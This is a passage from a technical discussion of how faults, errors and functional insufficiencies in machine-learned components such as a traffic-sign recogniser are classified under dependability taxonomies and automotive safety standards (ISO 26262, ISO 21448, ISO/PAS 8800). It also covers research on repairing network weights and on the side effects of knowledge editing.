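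Another possibility is that the specification was at fault. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that this road vehicle safety standard assumes a complete specification against which engineers can verify each step of the design. A training set replaces that specification and is necessarily incomplete. They also cite an argument that some functions, such as recognising a pedestrian, cannot be specified at all. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, explains why, using a dictionary definition of a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" includes them, but then somebody has to define "person". The white paper counts the data set as part of the specification because data may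 be the only way to state what such a function should do.

If the training set had no snowy signs, it didn't specify what the recogniser should do with them, which is a specification fault. Calling this omission a fault explains failures in which everybody followed instructions. But every training set is incomplete, so if incompleteness alone is a fault, every trained network has one, and the term no longer separates good networks from bad ones.

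The remaining answer is that there is no fault. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts ordinary programs, where any difference between actual and expected output indicates a bug, with neural networks, which cannot guarantee complete accuracy. A misclassification therefore need not imply a bug. Delseny and colleagues turn this into a proposal for engineers. They distinguish random errors, which vary unpredictably, from systematic errors, which recur under the same conditions. ISO 26262 covers both kinds in hardware but only systematic ones in software. Machine learning produces both, they argue, so the specification of a learned component should include an acceptable error rate, as it does for hardware. (Vehicle safety standards also have a term, *functional insufficiency*, for performance limits that cause hazards without a malfunction.)

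A trained network usually gives the same answer to the same picture, so its errors are not random in the way that a light bulb's burning out is. The randomness comes mostly from which pictures the camera takes on the road. The same misreading can therefore look like a random error to someone who counts failures per hour and like a solid (reproducible) fault to someone who has the picture.

### A recogniser that meets its requirement

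Suppose the manufacturer requires the recogniser to read 99 per cent of signs correctly. In a test of 100,000 signs it misreads 800. The requirement allows 1,000, so the recogniser passes with an accuracy of 99.2 per cent. Luck is an unlikely explanation. If the true accuracy were exactly 99 per cent, the number of misreadings would vary around 1,000 with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 31, and 800 is more than six standard deviations below that. (This assumes that the test signs are independent and representative of the road, which is hard to establish.)

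Whether each of the 800 misreadings is a failure depends on the system and on how its service is described.

| System and service | Is one misreading a failure? | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The recogniser, which must read 99% of signs correctly | No, because failure means exceeding the permitted error rate | Nothing to find while the rate holds |
| The recogniser, which must show the current speed limit | Yes, whenever a wrong limit reaches the dashboard | The weights, or an earlier cause in the training pipeline or specification |
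| A car whose speed assistant follows the dashboard | Only if the car's behaviour becomes incorrect, for example if it speeds up in a 30 zone | The misreading, together with a design that trusts a single reading |

The choice between the first two rows depends partly on how failure is defined. According to Khlaaf, the definition in ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765 includes an inability to perform "within specified limits", and 800 misreadings are within the limit. The 2004 taxonomy defines failure relative to the function, which is to show the right speed. Under this definition, each misreading is a failure and the 99 per cent is a reliability target, which can be met despite some failures, just as a batch of light bulbs can meet its guarantee even though some burn out.

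Researchers who study damaged hardware use a different baseline. *FTT-NAS* (2020) counts a functional error only if the network's top choice differs from a "golden result", which in that field normally means the output of the same network on sound hardware. A mistake that the undamaged network also makes would not count, so the trained weights are correct by definition.

The car's engineers will find it more useful to count every wrong reading, because they have to protect the car from each one. They also need an hourly error rate, which they cannot calculate from accuracy alone. Delseny and colleagues calculate this rate for a pedestrian detector that makes one error in 1,000. It fails 0.06 times an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, and 0.001 times an hour in the countryside with one obstacle an hour. If the recogniser meets one sign a minute, its error rate of 0.8 per cent gives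 60 × 0.008 = 0.48 misreadings an hour, or about one every two hours. By comparison, aviation rules allow a large transport aircraft to lose a function such as flight control at most once in a billion hours.

When a model's error rate is much higher than the acceptable risk, Delseny and colleagues want an independent safeguard elsewhere in the system. The car might check each reading against a map. If it has no safeguard and speeds up after a single false "80", the car has a development fault even if the recogniser has none, because the car's designers relied on a component that they knew would err on about one sign in 125.

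The total of 800 also doesn't show how the misreadings are distributed. Suppose 1,000 of the test signs had snow on them and all 800 misreadings were of these signs. The recogniser still meets its requirement, but it reads only 20 per cent of snowy signs correctly. Few people would accept this as expected statistical error. The errors share a condition, and an engineer can point to the lack of snow in the training data or to a requirement that sets one figure for all weather. Salay and colleagues warn that safety-critical cases are often rare and so may be under-represented in the training set. The case for "no fault" is strongest when the errors are scattered and nobody can find a condition they share.

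### Four sources of prediction error

A category of expected error would be unnecessary if every wrong output had an identifiable cause. *A Characterization of Prediction Errors* (Meek, 2016) comes closest to showing that every wrong output has one. Its setting has a target function, which gives the right answer for every object, and a learning algorithm, which takes a training set and a set of features and returns a classifier. A prediction error is an object for which the classifier's output differs from the target function's.

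| Type | When it occurs | Example in the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling error | The training set contains a wrong label | Somebody labelled a snowy 30 sign as 80 |
| Representation error | No classifier that the algorithm can learn gets the whole training set right | The cropping code shrinks pictures until a 30 and an 80 look the same |
| Learner error | Such a classifier exists, but the algorithm returns another | Training stops too early |
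| Boundary error | The classifier gets a new object wrong, but retraining with that object and its correct label would put this right | The training set has no snowy signs, and adding this one is enough |

Meek proves that the list is complete. When a classifier misreads a picture from its training set, there is a mislabelling error if any label in the set is wrong. If all the labels are right, the misreading is a learner error if the algorithm can learn a classifier that gets the whole set right, and a representation error if it cannot.

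A classifier may instead make no mistakes on its training set but misread a picture outside it. We can then add the picture to the training set with its correct label and train again. If the new classifier makes no mistakes on the enlarged set, the misreading was a boundary error. Otherwise, the previous argument applies to the mistake in the enlarged set.

The proof guarantees that every wrong output can be assigned an error category, but the category may not identify the cause. One wrong label anywhere in the training set is enough for a mislabelling error, even if the label is on a roundabout sign and the network misread a picture of a snowy 30 sign. Meek also shows that mislabelling and representation errors cannot, in general, be told apart using the data alone. If two pictures look identical to the network but have different labels, either one label is wrong or the network lacks a feature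 that would separate them. Someone who knows the right answer has to decide which. For the pedestrian detector, even a person may be unsure of the right answer, and Meek acknowledges that the target function can be unclear in practice.

Some learner errors result from a sensible choice. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, which can make the algorithm select a classifier that misclassifies a few training pictures. They accept this because such a classifier may do better on new pictures. In the 2004 taxonomy, the penalty would be a deliberate, nonmalicious development fault, if it is a fault at all.

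Boundary errors are the hardest to count as faults. Each misreading occurs because a particular picture was missing from the training set, but any finite set lacks almost all the pictures a camera could take. If the missing pictures have something in common, such as snow, a careful team could have noticed the gap. If they have nothing in common, Meek's scheme shows what would have prevented each misreading but not what anyone should have done differently.

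### Two training runs with different seeds

Meek treats the learning algorithm as a function, so the same data and features always give the same classifier. Many real training programs also use a *random seed*, a number that determines, for example, the starting weights and the order of the training pictures. Training searches from the starting weights for a good set, and because there are many good sets, two runs on the same data can end with different weights. Salay and colleagues call this instability. The two networks may behave similarly even though their weights are far apart, which makes it hard to debug them or reuse an earlier safety assessment.

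Suppose the manufacturer trains networks A and B with the same correct code and data, changing only the seed. Each misreads 800 of the 100,000 test signs, but only 300 of those signs are misread by both. Each network therefore misreads 500 signs that the other reads correctly. Neither the training data nor the accuracy requirement favours one network over the other. Machine-learning researchers call such a training process *underspecified*. The manufacturer ships A, and A misreads a sign that B would have read correctly.

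The taxonomy classifies every fault as natural or human-made. This fault seems human-made, because people wrote the training program and started the run, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) includes the selection of random seeds among the decisions from which harm can originate. But the difference between A and B also resembles the difference between two chips from the same production line, one of which has a defect. The taxonomy treats such a defect as natural only in hardware, so if seed variation is natural too, it needs a class that is not among the 31, though the eight viewpoints can describe it.

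The viewpoint of intent does not give a single answer either. The error rate is deliberate, because the manufacturer decided to accept a rate of up to 1 per cent. Somebody may also have chosen the seed, but nobody decided that the recogniser should misread this sign, so the individual misreading is not deliberate.

Capability raises a similar problem. A more skilled team might reduce the error rate of both networks, but no team, however skilled, could have predicted which 500 signs a network trained from a given seed would misread. Lack of competence can explain a poor training process or a failure to train and compare several networks, but it does not explain why A rather than B misreads a particular sign.

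If the manufacturer later finds that most of the 500 signs only B misreads are snowy, the choice of seed matters a great deal, and B would have failed a separate accuracy requirement for snow. The specification then has a real fault, which engineers can correct. If the 500 signs have nothing in common, no reasonable requirement would separate the networks.

Seed variation also offers some protection. The manufacturer could install both networks and show a limit only when they agree. The system would then show at most 300 wrong readings instead of 800, but it would withhold at least 1,000 readings. Ariane 5's identical inertial units offered no such protection, because the same input stopped both. Salay and colleagues recommend redundant recognisers with different models and training sets, which should share fewer errors than two runs of the same program. Delseny and colleagues warn that it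 is difficult to estimate how far such differences prevent shared failures.

### Locating a fault in the weights

Dependability engineers remove a fault by finding and correcting it. If nobody can do this for weights, the claim that weights contain faults has little practical use.

*Arachne* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019) tries to correct errors in image classifiers, including one that reads German traffic signs, by changing some of their weights. For a misread picture, the program looks for weights in the last layer that strongly influence the output and for which a small change would greatly reduce the error. It then searches for new values that correct the misreading while preserving the answers to 200 pictures the network already reads correctly.

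The first networks tested had deliberately been trained for too short a time. In 30 attempts per network, each on one randomly chosen picture, the program succeeded 63 per cent of the time for traffic signs, 37 per cent for CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of everyday objects and animals, and 20 per cent for pictures of clothes. It never succeeded when it changed randomly chosen weights in the same layer.

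They also compared these repairs with retraining on groups of five pictures that shared a common type of mistake. A repair counted as successful if it corrected at least one of the five and spoiled none of the 200. For one common confusion between traffic signs, the direct repair succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts and retraining in 3 per cent. Retraining improved overall accuracy but almost always spoiled something. *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) still argues for modifying the weights directly, partly because retraining is not guaranteed to repair a specific defect.

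Direct repair also had side effects. After repair on CIFAR-10, the network classified 27.5 per cent fewer training pictures of cats as dogs, but it misclassified more dogs. The repair moved the boundary between the two classes, which is different from correcting a wrong line of code.

Sohn and colleagues caused the misreadings themselves by stopping the training early, so the known cause was in the training process. Changing a few weights removed the misreadings, but that does not show that the program had found faults. Sohn and colleagues leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a fault and use the word only for convenience. In their view, people introduce faults into code, whereas misbehaviour in a network emerges from training and developers expect some of it.

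*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a stronger reason for doubt. Wang and Veitch studied a language model with 1,024 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. An earlier method had used statistical tests to find 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness. With that method's own way of changing the heads, these 16 worked far better than random ones. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible change for any given set of heads, 16 random heads often worked just as well as the selected ones, and about as well as training the whole model. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

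A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited place was responsible. The result also somewhat weakens the evidence from *Arachne*, where changing random weights failed, because a better search might have found a repair. But the *Arachne* experiment changed only a handful of weights in one layer, so the two results do not contradict each other.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers that seem to matter most when a model recalls a fact with the layers where editing that fact works best. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA. It was only 0.33 in another, Dream, because edits also worked well in layers that seemed to matter little for recall.

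A defender of faults in weights can reply that ordinary bugs do not have a unique location either. Engineers can correct the missing division by 255 in the cropping code or in front of the network. But they can decide where it belongs by amending a specification to assign the division to one part. The weights have no specifications of their own, so engineers can test a repair only by the behaviour of the whole network. Faults are easier to find in the programs that build and train networks. *DeepLocalize* (2021) reports a tool that detected faults in 34 of 40 real deep learning applications and located 21 of them. The best debugging method in Keras, a widely used library, detected 32 and located none.

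### Side effects of editing

Research on *knowledge editing* shows what happens after many repairs. Knowledge editing changes single facts in a language model without retraining it, for example when a country elects a new president. An outdated fact is an unusual kind of fault because the weights may have been right when training ended, but repairing it poses the same problem as repairing other faults.

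*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that methods that modify a model's parameters consistently damaged its core abilities. A simple alternative that stores new facts outside the model and looks them up when needed did better in every condition tested.

Their explanation concerns the activations inside the network, the numbers that a layer passes on. These vary strongly in some directions and hardly at all in others. For *n* sample inputs, let σₖ be the singular value that measures the variation in direction *k*, so that the typical size of the signal in that direction is σₖ/√n. If an edit shifts the activations by cₖ in the same direction, the relative change is

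Rₖ = √n · |cₖ| / σₖ

When the singular value σₖ is small, even a small shift is large relative to the normal signal in that direction. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value is about 4,922 and the smallest about 0.00004, so a shift of a given size is about 128 million times larger, relative to the normal signal, in the weakest direction than in the strongest. Ren and colleagues do not assume that the weak directions carry meaning, so the formula shows where a network is fragile, but experiments are needed to establish a loss of ability.

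Standard checks can miss the damage that editing does to a model. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, ran five combinations of model and editing method through 1,000 successive edits. In three of them, scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell to the level of guessing. On the standard checks, every edit still registered as successful and unrelated answers appeared unaffected.

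Anand also measured how much a model relies on its learned answer versus a conflicting passage in its input. With one cautious editing method, the MMLU score stayed the same to four decimal places, but the spread of this measure across unedited facts shrank by 36 per cent. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) likewise argues that existing benchmarks neglect negative cases, so shortcuts can be mistaken for new knowledge.

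Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, link general abilities to the strongest directions in the weight matrices and protect those directions during editing. They report that this substantially preserved general abilities through as many as 20,000 edits, so the earlier results do not prove that editing must fail. Ren and colleagues stress weak directions, but in the activations rather than the weights, so both accounts could be right. An edit to the weights is maintenance, which the taxonomy treats as development. It can introduce new development faults far from the one it removes, and a manufacturer that tests only the repaired signs could miss them.

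### Failure modes and "bugs"

Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning has distinctive faults but no distinctive failure modes. Some of the faults that earlier writers listed for neural networks are not specific to them. For example, a neuron that randomly changes its connections during use is a conventional fault in the software that runs the network. Faults in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set are specific to machine learning, but they can only raise the error rate, so the component gives an incorrect output for some input. Because most software fails in the same way, Salay and colleagues conclude that the existing ISO 26262 rules for analysing failures still apply.

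The argument works because "incorrect output" is a very broad category, which is enough for an engineer who asks only what a wrong speed limit does to the car. The category is less helpful for estimating how often wrong outputs will occur or whether two components will produce them together. Delseny and colleagues disagree with Salay and colleagues here, holding that current software standards do not suit learned components because the standards leave out random errors. They also note that missing a pedestrian is far worse than braking for one who is not there, although both are incorrect outputs. A hand-written pedestrian detector could make the same two mistakes, so this distinction is not specific to machine learning.

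The dispute over the word "bug" is mainly about responsibility. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that developers could avoid blame by presenting bugs as inevitable. She returned to the subject in a 2022 paper with Cooper and other colleagues. They concede that the excuse is now more plausible, because even a well-trained model makes mistakes and a model with perfect accuracy is usually suspect. Many experts would call statistical errors a feature of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues argue that the effect on accountability is the same, because nobody has to answer for an error that everybody accepts as unavoidable.

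They illustrate this with an imaginary system that detects skin cancer and has an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. If it performs as promised, its developers can say they expected the mistakes. If it performs much worse, they can blame a "bug" instead of admitting negligence or a poor match between the training data and the patients. Delseny and colleagues propose putting an error rate in the specification, which would make it harder to blame a bug. A substantial drop below 94 per cent would then be a failure by the developers' own standard, and somebody would have to look for the fault. The specified error rate would not protect patients whose wrong diagnoses were among the expected 6 per cent, so the clinic also needs a second check that does not depend on the model.

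## Functional insufficiency in safety standards

The recogniser can misread a snowy sign even when each of its parts does what its makers built it to do. ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for electronic safety, does not cover this case. It deals with hazards from *malfunctioning behaviour*, in which an electronic system deviates from its intended functionality, and it assumes that the intended functionality is safe. Its methods prevent or control random hardware failures and systematic failures such as design mistakes. They do not reveal a fault in a recogniser that has sound hardware, correct code and an error rate within its requirement.

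### Hazards without a malfunction

A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), fills this gap. It replaced a provisional version from 2019 and covers systems that can behave dangerously even when they are free from the faults in ISO 26262. Such a system may be unable to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with changes in sensor input or weather, or make a decision that people on the road do not expect. According to its introduction, these causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. The standard excludes airbags and stability control because engineers already have trusted ways to test them.

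The same event on the road can fall under different standards, depending on its cause. Suppose a car brakes hard on a clear motorway. If a damaged chip in the brake controller caused this, it is a malfunction and ISO 26262 applies. If the emergency braking system mistook a road sign for a vehicle ahead, an example from ISO 21448, nothing is broken and ISO 21448 applies. If an attacker sent the command, the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 applies.

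ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of AI systems and extends ISO 21448 for their insufficiencies. It also covers some systems that ISO 21448 leaves out, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance but does not need to interpret the surrounding traffic. Because AI has many uses in cars and changes fast, the document contains principles more than detailed requirements. In February 2026, little more than a year after publication, ISO moved it to the stage "to be revised".

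### Definitions and the causal chain

The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 defines the central terms as follows. The examples are from the traffic-sign recogniser.

| Term | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional insufficiency | "insufficiency of specification or performance insufficiency" | Either of the next two |
| Insufficiency of specification | A "specification, possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it | The requirements omit illuminated motorway signs |
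| Performance insufficiency | A "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it | The network often misreads signs in rain at night |
| Triggering condition | A "specific condition of a scenario" that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour | A wet sign at night |

The last three definitions require either hazardous behaviour or a system that cannot prevent, or detect and mitigate, a foreseeable *indirect misuse*. For example, a driver might fall asleep while supervising an automated system.

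By these definitions, a limitation that never contributes to danger is not an insufficiency. If the recogniser confuses two kinds of parking sign and the car uses neither reading, the recogniser is inaccurate but has no functional insufficiency. ISO calls a limitation a "potential" insufficiency until engineers have established a link to hazardous behaviour.

The insufficiency may be in a single element, such as the network. When a triggering condition activates it, the element produces an *output insufficiency*, for example a wrong sign type. This can lead to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle, alone or together with output insufficiencies of other elements. The hazardous behaviour causes harm only if somebody is in danger and nobody regains control in time.

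One of the standard's examples involves two insufficiencies. A car steers itself on the motorway while the driver supervises, and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. An insufficiency in the road sensors can put the car on a wrong path, and another in the driver camera can leave an inattentive driver undetected. Harm occurs only if the triggering conditions for both insufficiencies are present while the driver is inattentive.

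ISO/PAS 8800 extends this chain back to the root causes of an insufficiency. UL, a company that certifies products, illustrates the chain with an animal that is missing from the training data:

1. **Root cause:** An inadequate specification of the training set leaves out a class of animal.
2. **Insufficiency:** The model has not learned to recognise that animal.
3. **Triggering condition:** The animal is on the road.
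4. **Error:** The model misses the animal or takes it for something else.
5. **Hazard:** The car may drive into it.

UL calls this a specification insufficiency. An engineer who examined only the finished model could equally call it a performance insufficiency, since the model lacks an ability it needs. The label depends on how far back the investigation traces the fault, as does the choice between blaming the weights and the pipeline.

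### Burton's contract

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) builds a similar chain from the 2004 dependability model. An insufficiency in the trained model replaces the fault, and a triggering condition in the input exposes it, causing an erroneous output. This becomes a safety-related failure only if the next processing step, such as the recogniser's score filter, does not compensate well enough to prevent an unsafe action. Bugs in the runtime and damage to the chip can produce the same errors, but Burton leaves them to functional safety standards such as ISO 26262.

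To say what counts as acceptable behaviour, he uses a *contract* with two parts. The assumptions A describe the inputs for which the system has to work, and the guarantees G describe what its output must then be like. If M is the learned component together with its post-processing, the contract is

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Whenever an input meets the assumptions A, the output must meet the guarantees G. For the recogniser, A might require that the sign is at least 30 pixels wide and no more than half covered, and G might require that the reading is correct. The contract doesn't cover a sign completely buried in snow, so engineers need a separate argument that the assumptions hold on the road.

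The guarantees are hard to write because a requirement such as "Detect a pedestrian in the road" does not specify the distance, how much of the pedestrian may be hidden, or how many misses in a row the car can tolerate. Burton's guarantees can also cover how robust the component is to small changes in the input and how reliable its scores are. For example, about 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 should be correct.

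Nobody can check every possible picture, and a single misreading would break a contract that demands a correct answer each time. Burton therefore gives a probabilistic version. Let p(i) be the probability that input i occurs in use, and AC the acceptance criterion, the lowest success rate that is tolerable:

(sum of p(i) over inputs that meet A and G) / (sum of p(i) over inputs that meet A) ≥ AC

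An error on a common picture now costs more than an error on a rare one. But p(i) covers everything a camera might see on the road, and nobody knows it exactly. In practice engineers measure a failure rate on test pictures:

λ = (test inputs that meet A but not G) / (test inputs that meet A)

and require 1 − λ to exceed AC. Here every picture has the same weight, so the result is a good estimate only if the test set resembles the road. Burton also wants the test set to be capable of revealing failures, which is a slightly different aim. A representative set contains few rare and difficult pictures, whereas a set full of them exaggerates the failure rate.

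### More night rain, same weights

Suppose the recogniser misreads 0.1 per cent of signs in daylight and 4 per cent in rain at night, and meets no other conditions. It must read 99.5 per cent of signs correctly. The manufacturer tests it in a dry country, where 5 per cent of signs appear in night rain, then sells the car in a wet one, where 20 per cent do.

| Share in night rain | Daylight errors | Night-rain errors | Success rate | Result |
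|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 × 0.1% = 0.095% | 0.05 × 4% = 0.2% | 99.705% | Pass |
| 20% | 0.80 × 0.1% = 0.08% | 0.20 × 4% = 0.8% | 99.12% | Fail |

If the share of night rain is s, the error rate is 0.1% + 3.9% × s, which reaches the permitted 0.5% when s is about 10.3%. The error rate exceeds this limit when the car crosses the border, even though the model's weights have not changed.

When a recogniser passes its test in a dry country and then fails in a wet one, it is hard to say what kind of fault has appeared. The fault is unlikely to be in the weights, because the recogniser still gives the same answer to every picture as before, so any fault in them was already there when it passed the test.

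Like an interaction fault, the rain comes from outside the system during use, but it is ordinary weather that the recogniser's makers expected. The recogniser would have misread the same wet sign in the dry country too. Only the frequency of wet signs has changed, and the 2004 taxonomy has no class for such a change.

Burton's contract doesn't settle the matter either, because its assumptions apply to one input at a time. They can exclude night rain, but they cannot limit it to 10 per cent of signs. That proportion depends on p(i). If p(i) changes, the recogniser can go from acceptable to unacceptable while its weights, assumptions and guarantees stay the same.

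The fault most plausibly lies in the manufacturer's belief about p(i). If it approved sales in the wet country based on figures from the dry one, it made an unwarranted assumption, which Avizienis and colleagues count among specification faults. The answer is less clear if the manufacturer estimated p(i) correctly and the weather changed years later. Nobody made a mistake during development, but somebody has to notice the change. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, in which manufacturers monitor for problems in the field. A manufacturer that neglects this could be at fault even though its original estimate was sound.

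A separate requirement for night rain, like the one for snow, would avoid much of the difficulty, and Burton's possible guarantees include limits on how errors are distributed across classes of input. The recogniser scores 96 per cent in night rain, so it would miss a 99.5 per cent requirement in either country, however often it rains there. However, perhaps no available network can meet such a requirement. The manufacturer would then have to switch the function off on rainy nights or protect the car in another way.

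### Whether an insufficiency is a fault

ISO 21448 treats functional insufficiency as a new category, but its introduction says, "One could interpret the functional insufficiencies addressed in this document as systematic faults." It justifies a separate standard on the grounds that insufficiencies need different measures.

People who consider "functional insufficiency" only a new name can point out that the 2004 taxonomy already contains most of the chain. An insufficiency is inside the system, dates from development and has no effect until a particular condition activates it, as with the night-format bug and the camera's small picture. The triggering condition is the activation pattern, and the output insufficiency is an error that may or may not propagate. An incomplete specification is a specification fault under either name. ISO 21448 gives the example of an uncommon road sign that the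 specification omits, almost the same as the forgotten motorway signs.

They can also argue that the gap was in ISO 26262, not in the taxonomy. Under ISO 26262, a system that works as designed cannot malfunction. The taxonomy defines failure relative to the system's function, so a false "80" is a failure even if the system works as designed.

The case for a new kind of cause is better for performance insufficiencies. ISO's examples include limited sensor range and limited computing power. A camera that detects obstacles up to 80 metres away has no defect, and no camera with unlimited range exists to replace it. The same camera is sufficient in a slow delivery vehicle but not in a fast car. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, and ignoring reaction time, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 93 metres from 130 km/h.

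But other faults also depend on use. The unprotected conversion in Ariane 5's software had caused no trouble on Ariane 4. A defender of the old classes can also argue that the fault is the decision to put a camera with an 80-metre range in a fast car, which people made during development and could have made differently. This argument works well for sensors but less well for a network whose remaining errors have nothing in common, because there may be no decision that a competent team would have changed.

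Triggering conditions also match activation patterns imperfectly because they include foreseeable *direct misuse*, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car ignores a stop sign. The 2004 taxonomy would class this misuse as a human-made interaction fault, whereas a wet sign at night is an ordinary input that activates a problem inside the system. ISO 21448 counts both as triggering conditions because engineers have to design for both.

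An insufficiency of specification looks like a specification fault with a new name, and many performance insufficiencies come from design decisions that the old fault classes cover. Functional insufficiency is most useful as a category for the remaining errors, because engineers can measure and reduce the risk from them without first agreeing that somebody made a mistake.

Engineers usually respond to a fault by correcting it or containing its effects. For functional insufficiencies, ISO 21448 also lists restricting the function, handing control back to the driver and designing against misuse. Engineers then compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres, and have to consider hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of yet. A team that treated insufficiencies as ordinary bugs might stop once it had shown that the code met its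 requirements.

In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour, Mahadevan and two other engineers at the chip company Qualcomm object to the habit of ignoring components that ISO 26262 rates "QM", for quality management. The rating combines how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well people can control it. QM means the risk is too low for any of the standard's special safety levels.

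Their example is a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. A perception component decides whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver may let go of the wheel where the car still needs manual steering. The functional safety analysis rated this hazard QM because the driver remains responsible for the car. Both this analysis and the one under ISO 21448 put the potential harm in the second of three injury classes (severe injuries, survival probable) and judged the situation "normally controllable". Under ISO 21448, however, these two ratings were enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk.

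Abbaspour and colleagues then assume, for their example, that this risk is too high, and they add a requirement for different kinds of sensing to confirm where the car is. The case therefore illustrates a procedure and is not evidence of how often such hazards occur. It also supports a new kind of cause less than it might seem to, because the analyses disagree due to the two standards' different thresholds for further work, and would still disagree if everyone called the underlying problem a fault.

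Testers can also search for triggering conditions. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool in which language models write scenes with blocked views, clutter or narrow passages. The tool runs each scene in the simulator Unity 3D and logs whether the condition exposes a "functional gap". It saves each scene to a file so that engineers can repeat the test after changing the system. This can turn some unknown triggering conditions into known ones, but only those that the language models can generate and the simulator can display realistically.

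### Stop signs in fog

BSI, the British standards body, has published a worked example of ISO/PAS 8800 that is close to the invented recogniser. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows a network that finds traffic signs for an automated car. He considers only errors from functional insufficiencies and assumes that others deal with hardware failures and with bugs in the platform that runs the network. His three safety requirements concern stop signs:

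- When a stop sign is within 80 metres, the network must detect it in the correct location in 95 per cent of frames.
- Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The network must place each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The second requirement is ambiguous. It presumably means that the network must avoid a false detection in more than 99 per cent of frames. But it could also mean that the probability of a false detection must not exceed 99 per cent, which would permit a network that falsely detects stop signs in most frames. If a team built to this reading, the result would be a clear example of an insufficiency of specification.

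The 95 per cent requirement also leaves a gap. If every sign appears in the same number of frames, a network can meet the requirement by missing one frame in 20 of each sign, which leaves the car plenty of chances to detect it, or by missing every frame of one sign in 20, in which case the car drives past that sign without detecting it. Hawkins notes that the system's designer can specify in how many frames the car needs to detect each sign. Burton's contract could also close the gap by limiting the number of misses in a row.

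For training and testing, Hawkins translates the three requirements into a single one, a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90 across specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, damage and obstruction. This measure combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are right and how well it places them, and its best possible value is 1. Because the measure combines all three, a network can make up for poor placement with fewer false detections. The measure also scores placement by how well two rectangles in the picture overlap, while the safety requirement is in metres on the road. Hawkins therefore asks developers to show that meeting the 0.90 threshold satisfies all three requirements.

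The data came from about 52,000 pictures taken on German roads, although the car is meant for the United Kingdom. The developers removed signs that do not exist in the United Kingdom, but this would not add British signs that have no German counterpart. That gap matters little for stop signs, which look alike in both countries. The developers also found too few pictures with heavy rain, so they added synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog.

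In the verification tests, the chosen network kept its precision of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The rain and fog problems fit the causal chain.

| Step | Heavy rain | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Root cause | Too few pictures with heavy rain | A camera-based system, for which fog is especially hard |
| Insufficiency | Potentially poor detection in heavy rain | Precision below 0.90 beyond haze level 0.5 |
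| Triggering condition | Heavy rain near a stop sign | Dense fog near a stop sign |
| Error | A missed or misplaced stop sign | A missed or misplaced stop sign |
| Hazard | The car does not stop in time | The car does not stop in time |
| Possible measure | Synthetic pictures with rain | Operation only up to a certain level of fog |

The developers address rain by training the network on more pictures, which changes its weights. They address fog by changing the contract, without changing the weights. If the car does not have to operate in dense fog, pictures of dense fog no longer meet the contract's assumptions, and errors on them no longer violate the contract.

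This restriction protects people only if the car can detect when the fog is too dense. A haze level of 0.5 is a setting in a program that alters pictures, so engineers would have to convert it into a quantity the car can measure, such as visibility in metres. The component that measures visibility may also have an insufficiency. The hands-off driving function described by Abbaspour and colleagues becomes dangerous in this way, when a perception component wrongly classifies the conditions as suitable.

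### General and aviation standards

Outside the car industry, the main reference is a technical report, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It applies to any sector and classifies uses of AI instead of causes of failure. A *usage level* describes the AI's task, and a *technology class* reflects how far engineers can use existing standards to show that the technology is safe enough. In Class I, an existing standard suffices. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts much of this framework to cars but does not use the classes explicitly. The classes could help an engineer decide which methods to trust before a failure, but they offer little help to an investigator classifying the cause of a misread sign.

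ISO and IEC are developing the report into a three-part technical specification, TS 22440. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* contains the requirements, and work on it began in May 2024. Part 2 contains the guidance, and BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for it covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* contains the examples and is a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

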